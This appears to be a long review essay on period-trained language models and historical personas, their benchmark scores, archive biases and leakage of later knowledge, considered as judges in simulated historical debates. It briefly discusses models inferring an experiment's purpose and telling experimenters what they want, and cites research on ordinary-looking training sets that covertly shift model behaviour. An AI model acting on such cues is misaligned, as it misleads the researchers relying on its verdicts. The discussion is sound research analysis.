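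Each question comes with a description of who is speaking and when. One question concerns how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to Western education in India, and the model must answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist writing in 1922. Basu gave the credit to Indians. One of the wrong answers, taken from a British government report of 1882, credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic, so a period style alone is not enough for a model to succeed.

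Of the questions, 359 require filling a gap in a passage, 273 require writing a new passage or line of dialogue, and 234 test knowledge or inference. The last group includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. For example, a radio hobbyist of 1924 could not have named the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s, so the model should decline to answer.

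The team avoided famous books and checked whether models had memorised the obscure ones. They hid 60 names that nobody could guess from context and asked four models to supply them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

The two ways of scoring gave opposite results. The first, likelihood scoring, uses the probabilities a model assigns to the real answer and several fixed wrong ones. The overall result is a Brier score, the average squared gap between those probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The base version of talkie scored best at 0.1574, compared with 0.1607 for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, and 0.1627 for talkie's twin trained on web text. On gap-filling, talkie gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time, and the twin did so 18.2% of the time.

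Training on old text must account for talkie's lead over its twin, but some of that lead only reflects style. Long answers contain many period turns of phrase, to which a modern model assigns low probability whatever they mean, and some modern models did worse than random guessing for this reason. The comparison excludes OpenAI's and Google's models because it requires probabilities that closed models don't readily provide.

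In the second way, models write their own answers freely. On 520 of the simpler questions, a Claude model compared each answer with the real one, without being told which was which, and passed the model's answer if it was at least as good. On the other 346, Claude compared each answer in turn with several real and false ones. A statistical method like those used to rank chess players then converted the wins and losses into partial credit, on a scale where a real period answer averages 90. The team also measured date fidelity, or how closely the style of the answers matched the target dates.

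| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 |
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 |
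| GPT-5.4, given the wrong contexts | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 on writing, and the instruction-tuned talkie scored 32.9. The team asked six people to choose between pairs of answers and found that each ten-point gap between two models adds about five percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. By that rule, a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer to talkie's about 70% of the time.

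The gap in knowledge and inference is more relevant to judging and even larger, at 92.3 against 22.6. The questions include multi-step problems, such as working out from an 1895 textbook how much force will move part of a lathe. Talkie's base version chose correctly 44.0% of the time under likelihood scoring, so some of talkie's failure comes from difficulty writing an answer at all. But likelihood scoring doesn't let a model work through an argument before it answers, and that is most of what a debate judge does.

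Two other rows in the table should worry anyone who plans to use a persona. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong descriptions of the speaker, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The description clearly matters, but the model kept about four-fifths of its score without a correct one. A model told to play a Leeds schoolmaster might therefore give much the same verdict as one told to play a bishop.

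After the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from 160 period books, the model wrote more convincingly and matched its target dates almost perfectly. But its gap-filling score, which depends largely on following the logic of a passage, dropped from 65.6 to 38.9. If a modern model is chosen for its reasoning, this kind of fine-tuning removes part of that advantage.

### Recognising a fitting answer

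A debate judge chooses between texts that others have written, so a model's ability to tell good period answers from bad ones may matter more than its own prose. Underwood and colleagues also tested this ability, by showing each model its own answers that had earned less than half marks, each next to the real answer. Every reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) did better than chance, choosing the real answer between 71% and 84% of the time.

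Choosing which of two texts better fits a described context is closer to judging than writing a passage is. On this evidence, writing scores probably understate how well a present-day model could judge.

The models may have managed it, though, by spotting machine-written prose. In an informal trial, the team asked Claude Opus 5 which two of four sentences about sleeves came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s, and it chose correctly. It rejected one of the others because a real fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve, and dated the other to about 1825–1835 from words such as "pelisse". This is impressive, but it is a dress historian's skill, and a historian can identify a genuine speech against women's suffrage without finding it at all persuasive.

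*Chronologic* has no questions about persuasion. Its correct answers are things people of the time wrote, and they don't show what would have changed a reader's mind. A model could therefore get every question right and still pick the same winner in the suffrage debate as a reader of 2026 would.

A defender of personas could reply that the judge only has to predict what the schoolmaster would have decided, without being persuaded itself. Historians make such predictions, and a present-day model might make good ones. But its predictions would draw on its knowledge of how opinion changed after 1900. If the model predicts that the schoolmaster would have changed his mind because so many people like him later did, the debate has not contributed to the prediction.

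### Whether hindsight helps

Underwood and colleagues think that hindsight may be useful. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that nobody understands the past by returning to it with an empty mind. Interpreters bring their own standpoint, and understanding comes when it meets the standpoint of the text, which Gadamer called a "fusion of horizons". The team suggests that keeping models ignorant of later history may be the wrong approach, and that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect more on how the past differs from the present. Their 2025 work also argued that no authentic conversation exists between a person of 1914 and a person of today, so any model that can hold one is no longer purely a model of its period.

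This argument suits a chatbot for students better than a judge. A student wants the past explained in present-day terms. A moral retrodiction test is meant to find a verdict that the present did not influence, and a fusion of horizons lets the present influence it. The judge also has less need to compromise, because both debaters can argue in the terms of 1900 and the judge only has to choose between two answers.

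A capable model may also work out what the experiment is for. Wilkens cites research in which two modern models, GPT-4o and Qwen3, inferred the purpose of a simulated social experiment in 53% of the cases examined. A model asked to judge a debate about votes for women as a reader of 1900 could easily guess the purpose, and might then give the verdict it thinks the experimenter wants.

Knowing how the past differs can lead to exaggeration as well. Underwood and colleagues read the answers of the best recent models and found that they exaggerated the features of old prose that depart most from present norms. Characters in nineteenth-century novels said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women became too pious. In a suffrage debate, a model could similarly make a schoolmaster more hostile to women's votes than most real ones were, because that hostility is a large part of what now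 distinguishes a man of 1900. Hindsight would push the verdict the other way. An experimenter who saw only the verdict could not tell which error was larger, or whether the two had cancelled out.

Underwood and colleagues expect the exaggeration to shrink because reasoning models can often identify it in their own work. Writing scores rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. But the newer GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6, and both still score well below the average of 90 for real answers.

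### Training modern models on one century at a time

Continued training might produce fewer caricatures, because the model learns from a lot of ordinary period writing and depends less on a description. Underwood and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training Qwen 2.5 7B on 119 books from 1875 to 1924. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy on gap-filling rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's 39.5%, and its Brier score improved from 0.1628 to 0.1601. That put it ahead of a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. The smaller model's accuracy on knowledge questions fell slightly. So a small amount of old text can teach a modern model what period prose sounds like, but the test doesn't show whether the model's attitudes changed with its style.

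*ProgressGym* had used the same technique in 2024 to produce models with the values of different centuries. It started with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, it trained both further on that century's books, newspapers, legal texts and speeches. It then trained all the models to follow instructions, using modern examples that GPT-4 had selected because they weren't tied to any period and expressed no moral preference. This avoids teaching present-day morals directly, although GPT-4 decided what counted as neutral.

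To measure a model's values, the team put 5,104 questions to it, which they had developed from moral dilemmas and from questionnaires about morality and worldview. They reduced its answers to 19 numbers, each for one aspect of its values. With the nine centuries as steps in time, they set three tests for methods of training AI systems:

- Follow: the AI system receives the preferences of one century after another and has to keep its own values close to them.
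- Predict: the system gets more credit for being close to the values of later centuries.
- Coevolve: the system also influences the model that stands for humanity, and the score depends on whether that model's values move in the direction that history took.

Training on the latest preferences did best in some cases, and projecting the trend forward did best in others. The researchers call these results exploratory.

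The third test sounds similar to a moral retrodiction test, but the team fine-tuned the human stand-in on the AI system's output, which changes the stand-in's parameters whether or not the output contains a good argument. A debate judge's parameters stay fixed, so only what it reads can change its answer.

The nineteenth-century model stops at about the right date for the suffrage question, but it blends a hundred years of opinion, and the Llama 3 model it is built on learned from modern text. *ProgressGym* acknowledges that its models show only limited ability to reflect how values changed over history, which a judge of 1900 would need to do. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026), a later study of language change, also favours training from scratch, reporting that models trained this way keep to the boundaries between periods better than a fine-tuned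 modern model does.

### How deep a period persona goes

A small amount of training can make a modern model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which training on outdated bird names was enough. They built a system that searches for ordinary-looking training sets, of about 150 exchanges each, that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data would not expect. One change they looked for was a nineteenth-century persona. They found the training sets using one small model, then tried them on five others, and 85% of the sets for this persona worked on all five. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training.

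These results suggest that modern models already contain a nineteenth-century character that takes little to bring out. This is convenient for experimenters, but the character may owe as much to costume drama and school textbooks as to anything written in 1900. Ye and colleagues also found that most of their training sets changed more than one kind of behaviour, so a judge fine-tuned on Edwardian letters could pick up unintended habits.

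A simulated judge needs a persona that keeps its beliefs under pressure. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether personas do this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They created fifteen personas, ten historical figures such as Darwin and five general types from a period. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. They made the model assert a statement in character and then challenged it with the fixed reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

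When told that experts disagreed, Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on 300 exchanges in character, stood by beliefs that later science rejected only 14.2% of the time. Prompted personas abandoned such beliefs even more often. The same fine-tuned model stood by 64.9% of statements that the person believed and that are still accepted today, so the difference is hard to explain by saying that real people might also waver when experts disagree. Darwin, for example, could not have known which of his beliefs would last, yet the model gave up mainly those that later science rejected, often without leaving the role.

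Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. It scores statements from 0, typical of false ones, to 1, typical of true ones. Fine-tuning raised the score of the old beliefs by only 0.05. The classifier may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, but its results agree with the model's behaviour. Both indicate that the persona changed what the model wrote with little effect on what it treated as true.

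In a suffrage debate, the schoolmaster could concede as soon as the debater for reform expressed doubt, because the underlying model was only imitating his opinions. He would still speak perfect Edwardian English, so it would look as though the argument had persuaded him. These experiments tested beliefs about facts, and a persona might hold its moral opinions more or less firmly. An experimenter would have to check this before trusting any verdict.

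More thorough training helps. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried Open Character Training. They wrote a short description of each person's voice and worldview, had another model answer questions in line with it, and trained Llama to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, they trained it on descriptions of itself in character. Llama then defended the old beliefs 62.3% of the time and was 37.5 percentage points more likely than before to deny facts discovered later. For a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the defence rate was 41.6%.

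This is the most promising way to create a persona that could serve as a judge, because it would keep much of a modern model's reasoning and add some resistance to pressure. But someone living now has to write down what the schoolmaster believes, and a present-day model has to supply his answers. How strongly they state his objections to women's suffrage could determine how much argument it takes to change his mind.

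## The case that neither kind of model speaks for past people

Sceptics think the problem for both period-trained models and personas is the source text. Most of what either kind of model has learned about 1900 goes back to what people printed and libraries kept, which can differ a great deal from what people thought. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which training makes the better judge, but both assume that some training could produce a good one.

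*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026) argues that these models reproduce the structure of surviving archives, shaped by biases of literacy, genre and preservation, and don't simulate past minds or populations. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. For suffrage, a textual claim might be that writers of the 1890s often put "vote" near "property". A discursive claim might be that the appeal to property was a respectable argument in print, and a population-level claim might be that most readers accepted it. The verdict of a moral retrodiction test is a population-level claim, and it is harder to support than most because it concerns what readers would have thought after a debate they never read.

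Some researchers do aim to simulate past people. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, which advertises a doctoral project called "Simulating the Dead", describes models of historical text as a way to simulate "plausible psychological responses". The people who build or propose the models tend to be more careful. Göttlich and colleagues call theirs condensations of archives that may reproduce colonial hierarchies. Popular Science quotes Varnum and colleagues as conceding that generalising from such models could be hard.

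### Who wrote and who only read

Nearly all British adults could read by 1900, but far fewer wrote anything that reached print. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) argues that talkie speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice", because white, male and elite writers probably dominate its training text. It points out that much writing was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and most digitised handwriting has not been transcribed. A model can train on a bishop's published sermon once someone has scanned it, but a mill worker's letter to her sister must also have been kept and transcribed. Even then, talkie's makers would have left the letter out, since they seem to have used only printed sources.

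The historian Benjamin Breen tested talkie before its release. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), he reports asking 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and place of residence. They overwhelmingly described themselves as men, surprisingly often from London, with occupations such as physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a typesetter). These answers only show which self-descriptions the model is likely to produce, so they are weak evidence about its opinions, but an experimenter who doesn't specify a judge will probably get a London gentleman.

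Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages, which would bring in French and German gentlemen but few Lancashire mill workers. Outsiders also cannot work out how much of the existing text women wrote, because the team has not released its list of sources, as Polay and colleagues complain.

Historians have the same incomplete archive, but they can reason about what is missing. Polay and colleagues mention work that maps enslaved people's lives from colonial ledgers and reconstructs Indigenous histories from oral traditions and the margins of colonial documents. "Absence in the record is itself evidence," they write. Training gives a model no obvious way to use that evidence. It adjusts the parameters to predict the text in the corpus, so a letter that nobody kept has no effect on them. If housemaids left almost nothing in print about suffrage, a model simulating a housemaid will give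 the opinions that other people attributed to housemaids.

Personas have a partial advantage here, because present-day models have also trained on those reconstructions. But present-day models have trouble representing diversity even among living people. Underwood and colleagues cite one study which argues that training gives models biases of their own that misrepresent how varied people are. They cite another which found that simulated survey answers were more biased than real ones and especially under-represented minority opinions. Models are unlikely to represent Edwardian minorities any better, since those groups left far less text. In their later *Chronologic* tests, Underwood and colleagues found no model of either kind that represented the past fully persuasively.

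### Published opinion and private belief

Even when everything a person published has survived, a model trained on it has learned only what that person was willing to publish. Breen warns that language models have no special access to the inner lives of the people whose words they were trained on. He thinks that asking one for Abraham Lincoln's private reasoning about emancipation will produce historical fiction.

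Differences between what people said in public and what they believed in private could bias a verdict on suffrage in either direction. A member of Parliament who praised women's good sense in public but dreaded their votes in private would make the record look friendlier to reform than people were. A newspaper editor who privately favoured the vote but said nothing, for fear of losing subscribers, would make it look more hostile. Printed text alone can't show which was more common.

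Published writing may also overrepresent people with settled opinions. Someone who published an article on votes for women had usually made up his mind, while an undecided reader, whom a debate could most easily move, had less reason to write one. A model may therefore have learned about suffrage mainly from the people least likely to change their answer, which would make simulated judges look more stubborn than real readers were. This is a guess about the archive, and nobody seems to have measured it.

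The difference between public and private opinion matters more for some research questions than for others. Legislators have to defend their votes in public, so published opinion may be a reasonable guide to how they would have decided. It is a worse guide to what a clerk would have concluded after reading the same debate at home.

### A cut-off date is not a point of view

A model trained on text up to 1930 is not a model of someone living in 1930. Breen asked 100 instances of talkie "what year is it?", and the median answer was around 1860. One reply to a question about the American president gave Buchanan as the incumbent and Lincoln as his expected successor, which fits the winter of 1860–61. Breen describes talkie as a "free-floating index" of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

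How models are trained explains much of this. According to Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, nothing in pre-training encodes a sense of time and the model treats all tokens equally, so a sentence from 1830 adjusts the parameters in the same way as one from 1930. The model can still pick up clues to a text's date from its subject and spelling, so a prompt can move it towards one decade or another. When Breen asked for poems, a modern-sounding prompt produced verse in a 1920s style, while an older style of prompt produced eighteenth-century rhymes. Post-training seems to have moved talkie to an earlier period. Levine and colleagues drew on manuals that include an etiquette book of 1859, and Breen finds the resulting chat persona closer to the late Victorian era than to the 1920s.

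The same objection applies to other period-trained models. The Ranke-4B project invites readers to imagine interviewing "thousands of educated individuals from 1913". A commenter in the forum thread *On what data is it trained?* replied that text up to 1913 could include everything back to Homer, so it is unclear why the model should have a viewpoint from 1913. This is a little unfair, because many educated people in 1913 had also read Homer, and old books helped form their opinions. But they knew those books were old and weighed them differently from last week's newspaper.

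In the suffrage test, the error would probably make the judge too hard to persuade. The organised British campaign for women's votes began in the later 1860s, so a judge whose attitudes centred on 1860 would have missed almost all of it, unlike a reader who had lived with the campaign for thirty years. A verdict against reform could then reflect the views of an earlier generation than the one the experimenter meant to simulate. A model's answers about the year don't show which period its attitudes come from, so the experimenter would have to check those separately.

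Breen suggests training models on the text of a single decade. That would give a sharper point of view, but it would exclude most of the text, and period-trained models already have too little. Prompting a strong present-day model to adopt a persona avoids some of the difficulty, because the model can distinguish what had and hadn't happened by 1900 if the prompt gives the year.

### Who the judge should be

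Even if a model could faithfully represent anyone alive in 1900, the experimenter would still have to choose which person to simulate, and "a reader of 1900" doesn't specify which.

A model asked to judge as a typical reader must simulate someone who barely appears in the historical record. This reader seems the natural choice if the question is whether open argument would have moved the public. More than half of British adults were women, and most people of either sex did manual or domestic work. The typical reader was nothing like the London physician whom talkie tends to describe.

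A legislator suits a different question, whether Parliament would have changed the law sooner. Legislators are also the judges with the best evidence. Breen notes that even members of Congress and Parliament who weren't famous left abundant papers, speeches and correspondence, and he suggests rerunning their debates with personas built from those documents. An experimenter could also compare some of the simulated members' opinions with their real votes. But every member in 1900 was a man elected by men. A simulated member might reject suffrage because he found the case weak, or because he preferred the existing electorate even though he found the case strong. Unlike a reader at home, a member also has to answer to a party.

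The third possibility is a group that includes the people the reform concerned. Its make-up alone could decide the result. Suppose that 30% of men and 60% of women would favour suffrage after the debate (the numbers are invented). A jury of men would reject it, a jury of women would accept it, and an evenly mixed jury would reject it with 45% in favour. Real women in 1900 were on both sides of the question, so adding them could push the verdict either way.

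Including them is fairer, but it can make the test less informative, because debate can correct a moral error only in judges who make it. Enslaved people did not need a debate to learn that their own enslavement was wrong. If they made up most of a jury on slavery, a verdict for abolition would show little about the power of argument. A jury of slaveholders would be a far better test of whether debate can correct a mistake, but its verdict would be a far worse guide to what a whole society would have chosen if everyone in it had been heard. Unless the experimenter reports who gave the verdict, readers won't know which of these two questions it answers.

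Breen proposes a way to include people who published nothing. He imagines using probate inventories, parish registers, court testimony and account books to construct a thousand plausible French people of the late eighteenth century, among them peasants, artisans and parish priests. They would debate whether to overthrow the monarchy, and the experimenter would see which arguments won in groups with different mixes of people. He also suggests rerunning the Scopes trial, the 1925 prosecution of a Tennessee teacher for teaching evolution, with another jury drawn from the same county. These ideas come close to a moral retrodiction test. Breen doesn't think the French debate would reveal what happened in 1789, and calls its output "structured speculation".

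The documents would make such people's circumstances more realistic than their opinions. An inventory records a widow's pots, linen and debts, but not what she thought of the king. The model has to supply her opinion from the rest of its training, largely from what printed writers believed a widow like her would think.

The experimenter also cannot simulate a population by running one judge many times. If a model gives a hundred verdicts on the same debate and sixty favour reform, the split comes from the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The split could match the division of opinion in 1900, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will.

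### The Time Machine Experiments

A September 2026 study by Yakura and colleagues comes closest to a working experiment with a period-trained model's moral opinions, but it tests people alive now. Psychologists have found that people tend to think earlier generations were more moral than their own, although repeated surveys show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time. Yakura and colleagues wanted to know whether talking to a model from 1930 would weaken this "illusion of moral decline".

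The experiment had 240 participants in the United States and Britain, 121 randomly assigned to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated, on seven-point scales, how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. They then talked with their model and tried to predict how it would complete four sentences that called for a moral verdict, for example on a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both. They had up to three attempts at each sentence, with feedback, and then repeated the ratings.

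At the start, both groups rated the people of a century ago above those of today. In the talkie group, this gap went from 0.80 points in favour of the past to 0.07 in favour of the present. In the GPT-5.5 group, it only narrowed from 0.61 to 0.54. The shift was 0.79 points larger in the talkie group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Nearly all the change came from lower ratings of the past, which fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group, while ratings of people today hardly moved.

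A short conversation with talkie can change what people think of their great-grandparents' generation for at least a few minutes, though no follow-up tested whether the change lasted longer. Whether their new opinion is more accurate depends on how well talkie represents that generation. If it mostly repeats the views of a narrow class of writers, participants' new picture of the past may also be mistaken.

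Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing valid conclusions from experiments of this type:

1. Historical grounding. Researchers should describe the text behind the model, say what the model is and isn't meant to represent, and report any check of its opinions against evidence from the time.
2. Temporal integrity. The cut-off must hold for the whole system that participants use, including prompts, added documents and safety filters. Asking the model whether it knows about later events can't establish this.
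3. Interaction specification. Researchers should report what participants saw and how much of it they fixed in advance, because their choice of questions and answers can create the very contrast they go on to report.
4. Comparative attribution. They should state what the comparison model holds constant. Talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability as well as in date, so the result belongs to the whole package and not to the cut-off alone.

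The study's appendix shows how much work the third requirement involves. The researchers started with about 420 candidate questions, mostly from old Gallup polls, and a second pool of 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. For the second pool, they chose questions on which public opinion had shifted a lot. After screening both pools, they kept eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Yakura and colleagues accept that the questions are a sample of contested moral positions, not of moral topics in general, and such a sample will tend to make the past look more foreign.

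The researchers then had to settle on one answer per question. They sampled talkie 25 times, plus one further draw as a reproducible reference, and prioritized answers on the side that the majority of draws took. Opinions on euthanasia and on hitting children were split, so a single answer to either question hides much of the disagreement among draws. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a position in 94 of its 300 initial draws, and the researchers had to restrict it to two options. A present-day model playing a Leeds schoolmaster might also avoid giving a verdict.

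The model also gave a one-word judgment first, and a second prompt then repeated that word and asked for the reason. The model wrote the reason after the judgment, so the reason can't have led to it. This was acceptable for a guessing game, but if a debate judge worked this way, its explanations would not be evidence of how the arguments affected its decision.

The check against history is the weakest part. The researchers compared talkie's majority answers with the earliest poll results they had, and the two agreed on five of the eight Gallup questions, or five of seven without the abortion question, which they suggest setting aside because the poll asked about specific cases. Tossing a coin for each of the eight questions would produce at least five matches 36% of the time. Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, six to 39 years after talkie's text ends. Yakura and colleagues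 say that agreement is evidence about the model's voice and doesn't test it against the opinion of its own era. The disagreements are just as hard to interpret, because public opinion may have changed in between.

On the second requirement, their article is inconsistent about which version of talkie they used. One appendix describes the version that participants met as instruction-tuned, and another says the historical model had no instruction tuning. They may have used one version for conversation and the other for the fixed answers. This matters because Claude models helped to tune talkie. If participants talked to the tuned version, part of what they took for the voice of 1930 would be Claude's influence.

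### An instrument without a census

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a model can be useful without representing a population. Yakura and colleagues describe talkie as a "generative extension" of what people wrote and preserved, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian call their Victorian model a "generative archive". Underwood gives a more general defence in Startwords' *mapping latent spaces*. He writes that historians rarely have access to minds and already find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, ruins and other patterns that no single author intended. It therefore doesn't trouble him that a model's text has no speaker behind it.

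Breen's preferred use for these models follows the same reasoning. He would use one to explore a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions, authorities and habitual associations that its writers relied on. For the suffrage debate, a model could help show which arguments a writer of 1900 would recognise, which authorities would carry weight, and which modern arguments would make no sense. Answers to these questions are discursive claims on Poibeau's ladder, and the archive is the right evidence for them.

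The reply works less well for a verdict. Yakura and colleagues could use talkie without knowing how accurate it was because they directly measured their participants' reactions to it. In a moral retrodiction test, the model's answer is the measurement, so researchers need to check the model against people's known views. They can do this for simulated people of the present by using surveys, as one team has done for simulated Korean citizens, but no opinion polls exist for Britain in 1900.

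An experimenter could get around this problem by recording the judge's opinion before and after the debate and reporting only the difference. If the simulated judge starts out ten points more hostile to suffrage than real readers were, the subtraction removes those ten points. But this helps only if the bias affects where the judge starts and not how far an argument moves it. A physician and a mill worker could begin with the same opinion and respond very differently to the argument that women who earn wages need a say in factory law.

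Experimenters could also check the judge one person at a time. Yakura and colleagues suggest training a period model further on a single person's writings up to some date and holding back the later ones as a test. For suffrage, the experimenter could choose politicians and writers who took a public position before 1900, some of whom later changed it, and see whether the models predict who changed position and which arguments they gave. Success would be real evidence that a simulated judge can follow a past person's reasoning, but only for people who published enough to train on and kept publishing. It could reasonably support claims about how the legislators and writers of 1900 would have judged the debate, but not about how the women who worked in the mills would have judged it.

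## Whether later knowledge and values reach the judge

Choosing the right person to simulate doesn't help if the model has already learned what happened later. A model meant to assess the suffrage debate as of 1900 could pick up the outcome from later text in its training data (temporal leakage). It could also absorb the moral attitudes that came with the outcome, with or without the facts (value leakage). Researchers have workable but weak tests for temporal leakage and almost none for value leakage.

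Most writing since 1918 takes women's votes for granted, so either kind of leakage probably pushes the judge towards reform. This makes one verdict more informative than the other. If a contaminated judge still rejects suffrage after the debate, the leak is unlikely to be the reason. If it accepts suffrage, the cause could be the debate or the leak. (Personas complicate this, because present-day models may also exaggerate the prejudices of the past.)

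### How later text gets in

TypewriterLM's training text was meant to stop in 1913. But when Luo and colleagues asked an early version about the end of segregation in the United States, its answer named the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and described what the act did. They traced the answer to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The records of their main source, the Harvard collection, date an ordinary book by the year it was printed, but may date a journal or series by the year it started. A volume printed after 1964 could therefore be dated 1789. The model also seems to have learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 from an annual report on American mineral resources that began in 1882. A model of 1900 runs the same risk with every Victorian yearbook or journal that continued past 1918.

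Later editors' notes are harder to find because they sit inside books that are themselves old. *Lüshi-1840* describes a medical classic in its pre-1840 Chinese collection that still contains 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924. Other books carried afterwords from 1914 and 1921. The cleaning rules covered the names of late emperors and modern scholars, and the collection looked almost clean when checked for those names. The notes turned up only in a second search, for signs the rules didn't cover. In an earlier attempt to date the books, a program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the name of the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

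Modern AI transcribers can add later facts even to a page that has no later notes, which is why Levine and colleagues avoided them for talkie. A transcriber might turn a blurred mention of "the war" into "the First World War", a name few people used before the Second World War. A date filter can't catch this, because the page has the right date.

Post-training is the remaining way for later knowledge and values to reach the judge. Claude's grading during post-training led an earlier version of talkie to write listicles. A preference for sounding fair to both sides, learned the same way, would be much harder to notice and would matter more in a judge.

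Some later knowledge got past talkie's filters. When asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office more than two years after its text was meant to end. It listed three New Deal laws and gave the wrong year for two. The released 13-billion-parameter version also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering.

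If the judge knows a fact from after its period, that is a sign that more later text got into its training data. A judge that knows about the United Nations, for example, probably learned of it from whole documents of the 1940s or later, which also contain a great deal of prose with no datable fact in it. That prose could affect a verdict on suffrage, even though knowing about the United Nations hardly would.

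### How surprising the future looks

One test for leakage measures surprisingness, or how improbable a model finds a text. A model that has read nothing about the 1950s should find descriptions of events in the 1950s harder to predict than descriptions of earlier ones. Luo and colleagues give the model a question asking what it thinks of an event, followed by a description of the event and its year. They score only the description and the year:

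bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, with the sign reversed. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it into bits. Dividing by the number of bytes (in ordinary English text, one for each letter, space or punctuation mark) lets us compare texts of different lengths, and models that split text into different tokens.

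The text "women voted." has 12 bytes. If a model splits it into three tokens and gives "women" a probability of 1/8, "voted" 1/4 and the full stop 1/2, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 2.079 + 1.386 + 0.693, or about 4.16. The score is then 4.16 / (0.693 × 12), or 0.5 bits per byte. Another model, trained on text in which women rarely vote, might give "voted" only 1/64 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before. Its NLL would be about 6.93 and its score 0.83 bits per byte.

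On real events, the base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte before its cut-off and 1.60 after. The figures were 1.14 and 1.61 for talkie, and 1.46 and 2.04 for GPT-1900. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model from Meta, stayed roughly level across the same three centuries. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The surprisingness of the descriptions, measured with talkie, rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

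So the cut-offs mostly hold, but an average over hundreds of events is little help in detecting a few later books in the training text. The surprisingness test in *Lüshi-1840* used Chinese chronicles compiled after the model's cut-off. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising to the Chinese model as events up to 1820. The same figure was about 1.00 for ordinary modern models. Yet the collection still held the 1924 editor's notes and at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and none of the paper's tests detected them.

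The same paper compares two smaller models, one trained on the pre-1840 collection and the other on that collection plus 2.7% more text, mostly court records and books from later reigns. The extra text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models gave nearly the same results for every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The test therefore measures how well the training text covers the events in question. It can detect tens of millions of characters of official history, but probably not a few hundred later prefaces.

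Measuring surprisingness also seems not to detect the effects of post-training. Later events were 1.41 times as surprising to Talkie as earlier ones before training with Claude's grading and 1.42 times afterwards, although that training had changed how Talkie wrote.

### Asking about events one by one

The other test measures recall. It uses HISTORY-EVENT, the same set of Wikipedia questions on which these models showed little knowledge of history. The set has 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Luo and colleagues used the 1,744 whose descriptions gave no year and which a modern Gemini model could identify and date. Gemini also marked the answers. The scores given earlier used a strict standard, which required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. A relaxed standard required only the detail.

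For events after the cut-off, any correct answer suggests a leak. The table gives the percentage of events each model recalled.

| Model | Before cut-off, strict | Before cut-off, relaxed | After cut-off, strict | After cut-off, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
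| TypewriterLM, tuned on the large set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the small set | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
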